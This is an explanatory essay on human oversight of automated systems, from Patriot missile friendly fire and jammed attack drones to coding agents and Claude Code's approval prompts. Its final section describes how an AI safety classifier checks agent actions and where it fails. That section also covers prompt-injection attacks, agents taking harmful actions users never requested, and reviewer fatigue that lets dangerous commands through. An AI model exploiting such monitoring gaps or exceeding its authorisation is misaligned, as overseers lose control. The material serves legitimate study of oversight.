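After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, without specific approval from an Air Force controller for each engagement. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of combat, because ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to ask permission. Luckily, Iraq fired no more of them at targets that Patriot was defending. In 2017, the Air Force still held the authority to approve Patriot engagements.

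Other changes gave people better information. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) lists satellite radio links between battalions and the headquarters that authorises engagements, better software for identifying and classifying tracks, and revised tactics. The Army also added oversight to its engagement decisions and began teaching trainees how to question the computer's classification. The British commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure.

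Training improved less. Hawley reported in 2017 that courses were not much longer and that the Army still moved people to other jobs before they became proficient. Crews made similar mistakes in tests when events did not follow the script. The Pentagon's weapons-testing office, DOT&E, said in its fiscal 2017 report that training "remained inadequate" for complex engagements, as it had been in three earlier rounds of tests.

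The military responded to a failure of supervision by adding supervision, which is evidence against the idea that such a failure forces operators to adopt full autonomy. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper on military AI from Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service. Patriot is a partial exception because the Army improved communications, software and procedures two decades after the system was introduced, although it had more trouble changing how it trained and assigned its people.

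### When the missiles come in salvos

Requiring a human decision for every shot is practical when there are few shots. Suppose 20 missiles appear at once, the operator has one minute to respond, and checking each missile takes 15 seconds. The operator can check four. In semi-automatic mode the other 16 get through, while in automatic mode the system engages them without a human check. Hawley accepts that such saturation attacks require a high level of automation, and warns that a crew that intervenes too much could be overwhelmed.

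A heavy attack also reduces the share of automatic engagements that are against friendly aircraft. If Iraq had fired 100 missiles instead of nine, and Patriot had made the same two errors, that share would have been 2% instead of 18%. Automatic mode, which was poorly suited to Iraq in 2003, may therefore be the right mode in a large missile war, even without better software.

The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *47 Seconds From Hell* describes a proposal from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, to have autonomous systems stop most threats 10 to 40 nautical miles away. A supersonic missile can cross that band in under a minute, and the center acknowledged in a draft of its study that the plan would "turn over decision making to machines".

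Commanders can limit automatic mode to ballistic missiles or to the duration of a salvo, and keep their own aircraft in protected corridors. A person then decides when and where the weapon may fire by itself, even if nobody can check each target. The F/A-18 shootdown shows that dividing targets by type can fail, because a false track can put an aircraft in the wrong category. Drones and cruise missiles probably make the division harder, because they fly more like aircraft than ballistic missiles do.

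According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, Patriot can still select and engage targets without a human under defined conditions, as can the naval defence systems Aegis and Phalanx. There appears to be no public account of how often Patriot crews used automatic mode in combat in 2025 or 2026, or how many errors they caught.

### Recent friendly fire

In most recent incidents with published details, people chose the wrong target. In December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired at two Navy F/A-18s returning to their carrier in the Red Sea during an attack by Yemen's Houthis. It destroyed one, whose two crew members ejected safely, and narrowly missed the other. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship had identified the first jet as an anti-ship missile and that investigators blamed the captain's decision to shoot.

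Much of the background resembles that of the Tornado's loss. The ship's IFF was faulty and its data link had been failing, but the sailors on watch did not know the IFF was down. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that they thought all friendly aircraft had landed. After the first report of friendly fire, the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to stop shooting for almost five minutes. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days operating with the strike group. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million to correct faults in Aegis, the ship's combat system, and started 15 training initiatives, so it too has tried to improve human control.

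Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait in March 2026, during the war with Iran. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences, and all six crew survived. TWZ (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti fighter was responsible, although the incident first looked like another failure of a ground-based system. Toropin's *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (2026) reports that another American aircraft shot down a US F-16 on 4 December 2026, after drone and missile threats near the Strait of Hormuz. The pilot ejected, and the investigation continues.

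These cases show that putting a human in the loop does not prevent friendly fire, but they are poor evidence that a machine would do better alone. On the Gettysburg, an automatic system would have used the same broken IFF and unreliable data link as the captain.

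## Drones that lose their radio link

The pilot of a small attack drone may be several kilometres away from it, connected only by a radio link that carries video to the pilot and steering commands to the drone. The Patriot crews in Iraq had a working link to their launchers, but if the enemy jams the drone's link, even an alert, well-trained pilot can no longer see the target or call off the attack.

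A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies that the link uses, so that the receiver can't pick out the real signal. The stronger signal at the receiver wins, and in open air the strength depends on distance:

received power ∝ transmitted power ÷ distance²

If a drone is 10 km from its pilot's transmitter and 1 km from an equally powerful jammer, the jammer's noise reaches it 100 times as strong as the pilot's commands. Soldiers tend to put jammers near whatever they want to protect, so the link often fails in the last part of the flight, when the pilot most needs to see. Hills and buildings can also block the signal as the drone descends.

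### What a drone can do when the link fails

The drone's designers have to decide in advance how it will behave when it loses contact. They have four main options.

| Design | Who chooses the target | What the operator gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Abort or return | Nobody, since there is no attack | The mission, and perhaps the drone |
| Continue to a target already chosen | A person, before the link failed | The chance to call off the attack |
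| Search for a target alone | The machine | The choice of target and the chance to call off the attack |
| Use a fibre-optic cable instead of radio | A person, throughout the flight | Range and freedom of movement |

A drone that loses its radio link takes the choice of target away from people only if it then searches for a target on its own. Aborting the mission prevents a deliberate attack, though an armed drone still has to come down somewhere. A fibre-optic drone unreels a thin cable that carries video and commands as light, so radio noise doesn't affect them. But the cable adds weight and limits the drone's range. It can also snag or break, so designers still have to choose what the drone does after a break.

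A drone that continues to a chosen target after losing its link is a mixed case, because a person picked the target but nobody can respond if an ambulance then stops beside it. Gunners accept the same limitation whenever they fire a shell. The limitation matters more the longer the drone still has to fly. At 100 km/h, a drone covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds, during which little is likely to change. If it loses its link 10 km from the target, it flies for another six minutes, and the decision to strike may be out of date when it arrives.

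### Guidance in the last stretch of flight

A drone that loses its radio link can still pursue a target using software that engineers call terminal guidance. The pilot marks the target on the video while the link still works, and the software keeps it in view and steers towards it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, treats this as continuing, after the link is gone, to pursue a target that somebody has already selected.

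It is unclear how much terminal guidance has improved hit rates in Ukraine. No independent trial comparing drones with and without it appears to be public, and both developers and the units that use their drones have reasons to report good results. Even an accurate figure from one part of the front might not apply to another. Suppose pilots hit the target on half of the flights where they keep their link and never when they lose it, while the software hits half the time regardless. The software would then raise the hit rate more in places where more drones lose their link.

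| Drones that lose their link, of 100 | Hits without guidance | Hits with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | 50 |
| 10 | 45 | 50 |

The same software multiplies the hit rate by 2.5 under heavy jamming and barely changes it under light jamming. A useful trial would have to record how often the link failed and compare hit rates against similar targets.

A hit rate also does not measure how often the drone strikes something the pilot did not choose, which is the most important number for safety. Tracking software can switch from one vehicle to a similar one beside it. Once the link is lost, the pilot cannot catch such errors, so the harm depends entirely on how often the software makes them.

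Terminal guidance lets an army attack through jamming while a human still chooses the target, provided that the pilot sees and marks the target before losing the link. If jammers cover the whole area where the target is hidden, the pilot cannot mark it. The army must then control the drone by cable, find the target by some other means, give up the attack or let the drone search alone.

### Two reports of autonomous killing

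Ukraine has tried letting drones search for targets on their own at least once, if the drone maker's account is right. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, an opinion article in favour of a treaty, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) describes a 2024 test near Bakhmut that became public only in June 2026. Ten drones dived into a field and killed at least two soldiers. He says this was probably the first time autonomous drones had killed people. The drone maker, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said that AI had identified the targets and that "we know everything will be dead" in the area selected for the attack.

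The evidence for this is fairly weak. The central claim, that software and not a pilot picked out the soldiers, rests on the word of a manufacturer with an interest in showing that his product works. Kokhanovskyy's remark also suggests that the drones selected targets very crudely. People chose the area, and the drones could apparently attack anyone in it, including a medic or someone trying to surrender. The Ukrainians seem to have run the test to find out whether drones could select targets without a pilot, and there is no indication that jamming left them with no alternative.

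In the other case, in July 2026, a Russian drone that looked like a small model aeroplane killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. It failed to clear a building on the way and exploded near civilians who were sheltering. A forensic analysis found that it was steering itself and had no link to an operator.

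The physical evidence makes this case better established than the Bakhmut test, although Castellanos-Jankiewicz does not name the investigators. It is less clear that the drone chose a target, because that depends on what the operators told it to do. He argues that they "selected a target category, not a victim". If they told it to look for propane tanks anywhere in the city, the machine chose the target. If they picked that particular petrol station, a person chose it and the drone hit the wrong thing because it flew badly. In either case, the victims died because the drone hit an obstacle, and even excellent software for recognising propane tanks would not have saved them. A pilot with a working link might have steered around the building.

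Jamming also makes it hard to verify what a drone saw or targeted, even after the strike. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that nobody can verify this, which is too strong, since investigators reconstructed the Zaporizhzhia flight he uses as an example. But they had wreckage in a city on their own side of the front. An army that sends drones behind enemy lines usually gets neither wreckage nor video back, so it may never learn how many of them struck the wrong thing. It can't stop these errors while the link is jammed, and it needs a count of them to judge whether the drones can safely choose targets.

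### How the Pentagon classifies weapons

The main US rules are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Directive 3000.09. Its categories of autonomous, operator-supervised and semi-autonomous weapons correspond closely to having a human out of the loop, on the loop and in the loop. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

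Under the 2023 version of the directive, one particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the original directive in 2012, considers this the most significant clarification in the new text (*DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, 2023).

Under these definitions, a drone with terminal guidance is semi-autonomous, because a pilot selected the vehicle it is chasing. A drone that flies into a jammed area to attack any tank of a given model is autonomous, even though a person chose the area and the model.

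The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a human in the loop, though officials and commentators often assume it does. Horowitz (2025) calls this assumption a myth in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Commanders and operators can exercise their judgment before launch, so the Pentagon could approve a drone that chooses its own targets.

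### Senior review and testing

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins and from three before the military may use them. Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode are exempt. Operator-supervised weapons are also exempt if they defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against very fast or very numerous attacks and target only equipment, not people. Similar exemptions apply to weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and to non-lethal weapons, such as jammers, that act only on equipment.

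An attack drone that searches alone after losing its link would not seem to qualify for any of these exemptions, because it has an autonomous mode and nobody can supervise it without a link. It would need both rounds of review unless the deputy secretary of defence waived them because of an urgent military need. Any one of the reviewing officials can ask for that waiver, though Scharre points out that in 2012 they had to ask together.

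It is hard to tell how strict the review is, because few weapons, if any, are publicly known to have gone through it. Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for updating the directive, confirmed in 2022 that no part of the department had yet triggered the full review process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that when campaigners asked again in January 2023, an official would not comment on individual weapons.

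The testing rules apply to semi-autonomous weapons too. The military must test a weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts to it, and test it again after significant changes. The tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If the weapon can't do that, it must end the attack or get more input from the operator before it continues. A drone with no link can't get that input, so it must end the attack.

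Scharre notes that one requirement has loosened since 2012 and another has tightened. Tests once had to "ensure" these results, but now they need only provide sufficient confidence. The original text limited only how long a weapon could operate, and the new one also limits where. He concludes that the Pentagon cannot field an autonomous weapon that is unbounded in time and space.

The directive includes jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure that designers have to consider, but it sets no maximum error rate. It assigns an under secretary to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, and it defines minimising failures as reducing them to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. Two reviewers could apply it conscientiously and disagree about whether one wrong strike in 100 flights is acceptable.

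### The rule for lost communications

The Department of Defense's original directive, as archived in February 2013, addressed jamming with a specific rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles. Designers had to ensure that, if communications failed or deteriorated, the weapon would not by itself select and attack targets that no person had already selected. It could abort or continue to the target its operator had chosen.

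The 2023 text does not contain that rule. Scharre doesn't mention its removal in his detailed notes on the changes, and the practical effect may be small. Under the old text, a weapon had to meet the rule to avoid senior review. The new text exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from review only if it has no mode in which it is intended to act autonomously, which has much the same result. A drone that switches to searching on its own when jammed has such a mode, so it needs review.

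The two versions differ in how they treat accidents. The old rule required a design that would not start selecting targets after losing contact, whether or not anyone had intended it to. The new exemption depends on what the weapon's makers intend. Testing should still catch a drone that starts selecting targets because of a software fault, but designers no longer have an explicit instruction about link loss.

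The old rule is evidence about alternatives to full autonomy. For more than ten years, the Pentagon expected armed drones to lose their links, but it did not let a lost link alone turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one. It evidently thought that aborting or finishing a chosen attack was good enough to build weapons around. Officials wrote the rule a decade before the heavy jamming seen in Ukraine, so it does not prove that either option works well under those conditions.

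### The 2026 rewrite

According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, President Trump signed a national security memorandum on 5 June 2026 that ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. The update was due in early September, so a newer text may already have replaced the 2023 version.

In a letter to the defence secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked what the Pentagon would do to reduce the risks if its revised autonomous weapons policy sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he was worried about unintended harm to Americans and their allies. That concern is reasonable after the friendly fire in Iraq. Shorter testing would be especially risky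 for drones without a link, because nobody can correct faults in flight that the tests missed.

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a defence bill that would turn some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law, so that rewriting the directive could not remove them. The bill would also make the Pentagon report incidents to Congress. These reports would be valuable if the military could find out about the incidents, but that is difficult when a drone never comes back.

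People who study the policy disagree about how much needs to change. Tan wants to update the existing definitions, not overhaul them. CSIS argues for a new definition that would treat the whole chain of software, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. This matters for drones because other software in the chain may have picked out the target before a pilot marks it on the screen, so the pilot could just be accepting a suggestion.

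### Anthropic's argument about reliability

Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon demanded that companies supplying AI models accept "any lawful use" of them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded in February and March with what Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls unprecedented coercive actions against the company.

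On weapons, Anthropic mainly argued that the most advanced models were not yet reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person. The Pentagon in effect answered that the law and the military's own rules, not the supplier, should determine how the armed forces use a product.

The Pentagon has a point that it should make the decision, since a supplier seldom knows the mission or the other safeguards against mistakes. But a model can be unreliable even when its use is lawful, so the Pentagon's reply answers Anthropic's objection only if the Pentagon's own testing would keep an unreliable model out of a weapon. The directive is supposed to ensure this, so the order to rewrite it within 90 days matters to the dispute. Neither side appears to have published an error rate for a model choosing targets.

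The argument also applies only loosely to drones on the front line. Anthropic sells large general-purpose models, while a small drone that recognises vehicles can use a much narrower program. Evidence that a general model makes too many mistakes doesn't establish whether the narrow program does.

### The November 2026 talks in Geneva

No treaty deals specifically with what a drone may do after losing its link. States have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts particular types of weapon through separate protocols. Its members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to start negotiating a protocol on autonomous weapons.

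Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority favoured negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states backed a one-year deadline. Stop Killer Robots gives its own count from halfway through the conference in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Le Poidevin (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*, that before the meeting began, the United States and Russia looked set to oppose negotiations.

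The convention works by consensus, so any state can block a decision. Russia held up the agenda on the first day. Over the rest of the week, supporters of a treaty made one concession after another to keep Russia and the United States on board. The proposed protocol became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. At about two o'clock on the last night, the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were removed by half past three.

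The conference agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" but did not settle its legal status. Løvold, who clearly wanted a treaty, thinks this process gives both countries a veto over binding rules. He concludes that states serious about such rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. Even on a more generous reading, the conference agreed only to further talks.

A treaty might not have solved the problem of jamming either. Castellanos-Jankiewicz notes that the experts' report prepared for the conference covers human control before and during deployment, but once a drone loses its link, people can control it only through decisions they made before launch. He fears that commanders could escape blame for a strike they could neither see nor foresee, and wants liability to extend to the companies that build the drones. Others argue that commanders are already responsible for the precautions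 they take before launching a weapon. If so, the rules would need to define which precautions are enough.

### Limits set before launch

A commander can restrict a drone in advance to a certain area, a certain length of time and certain types of target. In Manheim and Homewood's terms, these limits are controls, but nobody is watching in real time. They reduce the number of objects that the drone could mistake for a target:

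wrong attacks per flight ≈ (look-alikes present at the start + look-alikes that arrive) × chance of mistaking each one

Suppose there is one civilian vehicle that resembles the target for every two square kilometres, and the drone mistakes one in 200 of the lookalikes it sees for the target. Suppose also that six more lookalikes enter a 10 km² area every hour, and that proportionately fewer enter an area with a shorter boundary.

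| Area | Time limit | Look-alikes seen | Wrong attacks per 1,000 flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km² | 2 hours | 17 | 85 |
| 10 km² | 10 minutes | 6 | 30 |
| 1 km² | 10 minutes | 0.8 | 4 |

These figures are invented, but they illustrate how tighter limits can cut wrong attacks by a factor of about 20 without improving the software. The type of target matters at least as much. A warship on the open sea has few civilian look-alikes, while a soldier on foot has many and may also be wounded or surrendering, which software would have to recognise from a few seconds of video. By this standard, the drone's task in the Bakhmut test was about as hard as any a commander could have given it.

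The limits can also tighten during the flight. An article published by the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy, proposes that a machine should lose permission to do something as soon as the evidence supporting it weakens, and regain it only slowly. A drone that is no longer sure where it is might keep flying but lose permission to attack. The drone would not regain that permission at once if a clear signal returned for a moment. Other work from the institute calls for preset rules on when a machine without a link should continue, take another route, wait or abort.

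These proposals are still mostly theoretical, and they depend on the drone judging its own uncertainty correctly. But they describe many options between a pilot who approves every attack and a drone that finds and attacks targets without restriction, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that jamming leaves nothing in between.

Fixed limits cannot respond to anything their designers did not foresee. If a bus full of evacuees enters the permitted area, the drone keeps searching for as long as its time limit allows. The Zaporizhzhia drone killed three people, even though it may have had a narrow target and a short flight.

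### Does jamming force the choice?

The claim that losing the radio link makes partial human oversight impossible is strongest for an army under attack. Suppose artillery is shelling a town from behind a belt of jammers, beyond the range of any cable-guided drone, and the guns move too often for anyone to mark them before launch. Radio control fails, terminal guidance has no target to follow, and aborting the flight doesn't protect anyone. If the defenders have no other weapon that can reach the guns, they can either let the drone search alone or let the shelling continue. The army could lose lives by refusing to automate, whereas a robotaxi company that refused would have to pay wages.

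The army can still choose not to attack when jamming makes supervision impossible, and the 2012 directive assumed that some missions would end when the link did. The example also requires several conditions to hold at once. A drone needs only terminal guidance if someone can see the target before the link fails, and it needs no autonomy at all if the target is within reach of a control cable. Ukraine and Russia do not publish how many of their missions meet all the conditions, so outsiders cannot tell how common such missions are.

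Competition makes such distinctions harder to maintain. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, worries that battlefield incentives will eliminate human targeting. An army that has built drones to search alone in rare hard cases can also use them in easy ones. It would then be removing the human to save a trained pilot's time, even if it still gave jamming as the reason.

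## Coding agents and the approval prompt

A coding agent is a language model that writes and changes software by using other programs. Someone types a request, such as fixing a bug, and the model plans a first step and issues a command, such as opening a file or running a test. A surrounding program, called the harness, runs the command and returns the result, and the model chooses its next step. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times before the model finishes or the person interrupts it.

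The harness can also pause before a risky command and ask the person to approve it. Unlike a drone that has lost its link, a coding agent can usually wait all night for an answer and lose only time. Its supervisors therefore tend to have a working link and enough time to respond, but they run short of attention, understanding and capacity because one developer may get hundreds of approval prompts in a day.

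### How long a task agents can finish

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, rates a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that, as of a November 2026 update, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length was doubling every 3.6 months. At that pace, it grows tenfold in a year.

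The week is how long a human would need to do the task, and the agent may finish much sooner. A 50% horizon also means the agent fails about half the tasks of that length, so someone still has to find out which tasks it failed.

The exact figure is uncertain, because METR has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long they would take a person. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 40 hours could really be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, and at the current pace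 horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in about four months.

A tenfold increase in task length does not always represent the same amount of progress, either. Fithian (2026) calculated in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for the models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR's own researchers, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

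Agents do best where a program can check the result. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Everyday work also seems harder than the test tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the task lengths at which models succeed 80% of the time. Estimates based on METR's data were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured in its own work. The ratio is rough because Naam's estimates rely on a conversion from another capability index. But if he is even partly right, supervisors have more to correct than the METR-based estimates suggest.

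### How people supervise coding agents

Most stretches of unattended work are far shorter than a week. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions, many of them in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A typical turn, meaning the time Claude Code works before it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand turns lasted over 45 minutes by January 2026, up from under 25 minutes the previous autumn. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by August, the self-driving company Nuro was running research agents overnight.

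When Anthropic collected the earlier data, Claude Code asked for approval of each action unless the user changed the settings. New users automatically approved all actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. In the terms used for weapons, these users move from being "in the loop" to being "on the loop".

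That is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence that anyone is catching dangerous errors. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

Claude Code also stops by itself to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Like a robotaxi's request for remote help, this works only when the software detects its own uncertainty.

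Most of the published usage data come from Anthropic and describe its own product, Claude Code. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* is an outside study of turn length and human involvement, but it also uses Claude Code records.

### What people approve

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. One explanation is approval fatigue, in which people stop reading what they approve. But if only one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all prompts, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence of how many dangerous prompts users catch.

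To measure the catch rate, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. 143 testers refused it, a catch rate of 13.6%. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. By contrast, people in the visual-search experiments found most of the targets, even when targets were rare.

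Anthropic also gave the same commands to its classifier, which uses a language model to decide whether to block an action. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The published totals are enough to calculate how far the two overlapped.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, instead of 937 with the classifier alone, and raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught only 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, so they were a poor backup for it.

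The testers were not risking their own code, and a developer guarding a company's database might read more carefully. Anthropic also sells the product that did well in the test. Anthropic's data from real use also favor the classifier, but they are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

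Many people had already stopped reviewing. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks, and about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

### Letting software approve

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making the classifier the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains which actions the classifier checks. The harness immediately allows actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file. It also allows edits inside the project folder, because the developer can review and undo them later. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands and anything that reaches the internet.

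The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that errs towards blocking. If it flags the action, it evaluates the action again with written reasoning. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot lead it to a bad decision. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness passes the decision to a person, or ends the run if nobody is available.

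In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 dangerous ones from real sessions. With so few dangerous cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out errors nobody noticed, because Anthropic took it from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly classed the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

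Simon Willison, an independent developer, accepts that the classifier is better than constant prompts, but notes that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the test with paid testers. He worries more about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in a web page or file that it reads. Anthropic commissioned an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, to test this. None of 720 attacks succeeded against three Claude models using the classifier, while 5.83% succeeded against an OpenAI model with a similar automatic reviewer. The attacks were ten repeats of 72 scenarios, so up to about 4% of such scenarios could still work. Real attackers can also study the defence and adapt to it.

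Anthropic had less drastic options than replacing the human reviewer, such as asking fewer questions or confining the agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage. The company says sandboxes need a lot of configuration and break when a task needs the internet. The classifier adds oversight for people who had turned off every check. Anthropic concedes that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

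### Reviewing 600 actions

Careful review of everything quickly becomes unaffordable. Suppose an agent takes 600 actions in a run and a person needs 20 seconds to check each one:

600 × 20 s = 12,000 s = 3 hours 20 minutes

Checking ten such runs takes more than 33 hours, or over four working days. If software sends only 5% of the actions to the person, they check 30 per run, which takes 10 minutes.

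Safety then depends on what the software lets through. Suppose it flags 89% of dangerous actions for human review, the same share that Anthropic's classifier blocked.

| Arrangement | Review time for ten runs | Dangerous actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Person checks everything, as carefully as the paid testers | 33 h 20 min | 14% |
| Software passes on 5%, person equally careless | 1 h 40 min | 12% |
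| Software passes on 5%, person catches 90% of what arrives | 1 h 40 min | 80% |
| Software blocks what it flags, with no person | None | 89% |

In the second row, the filter saves time but makes the run slightly more dangerous, because a careless person approves most of what the software found. Even a careful person cannot catch the 11% that the software never passed on for review.

People may check a shorter list more carefully, because they miss fewer targets when targets are less rare. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the filter raises the share to about one in 56 of the actions the person sees. The software in the last row would also wrongly block two or three harmless actions per run at the 0.4% rate from Anthropic's tests, and the agent would have to find another way or ask.

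### Whether overseeing agents erodes skill

Mitchell and colleagues think that overseeing agents not only tires reviewers but also erodes the skills they need for oversight. They cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Companies use people's approvals to train and evaluate models. A tired reviewer approves whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, so training on those approvals could produce agents whose output sounds more confident and is easier to skim. The next reviewer would then have even less reason to look closely. They present this as a risk and do not claim to have measured it.

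Besides breaks, rotation and planted errors, Mitchell and colleagues propose ways to make it harder to review without thinking. Reviewers could write down their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind. The agent could finish a logical unit of work and present all its changes together, which makes related actions easier to judge. Employers could track whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, although Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance. They also propose barring people from approving actions they benefit from, and dropping productivity targets that reward speed.

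The testers' fall from 17% to 5% within a session fits the claim about fatigue, but it isn't evidence of a lasting loss of skill. Detecting that would require testing the same people over months. The distinction affects the choice of remedy, because a break can restore attention but not forgotten knowledge. Exposure is high, since Anthropic found that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

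### Approval at chosen points

Under an opposing proposal, people review only the actions where their attention matters most, because they cannot review everything. The developer requires the agent to get approval at certain points, such as before a payment or a software release. When the agent proves reliable at one kind of action, the developer removes the check for it and keeps the others. Autonomy then grows in small steps rather than through a forced jump.

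Anthropic's figures give this some support. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They may be rejecting plans because the plans are inconvenient rather than dangerous, but they are evidently reading them.

Past approvals are weak evidence that an agent is reliable. If reviewers catch only 14% of dangerous actions, about seven occur for each one they record, and a record with no dangerous actions may mean that nobody was checking. A developer who wants to relax a check needs better evidence, such as an audit of the agent's logs or tests with planted errors.

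Mitchell and colleagues also favour approval before consequential steps, so the two camps agree more than their conclusions suggest. But as errors become rare, supporters of graduated autonomy see a reason to withdraw the reviewer, while Mitchell and colleagues expect the remaining reviewer to get worse. Both can be right, in which case each check a developer removes makes the remaining ones somewhat less dependable, unless reviewers get practice in some other way.

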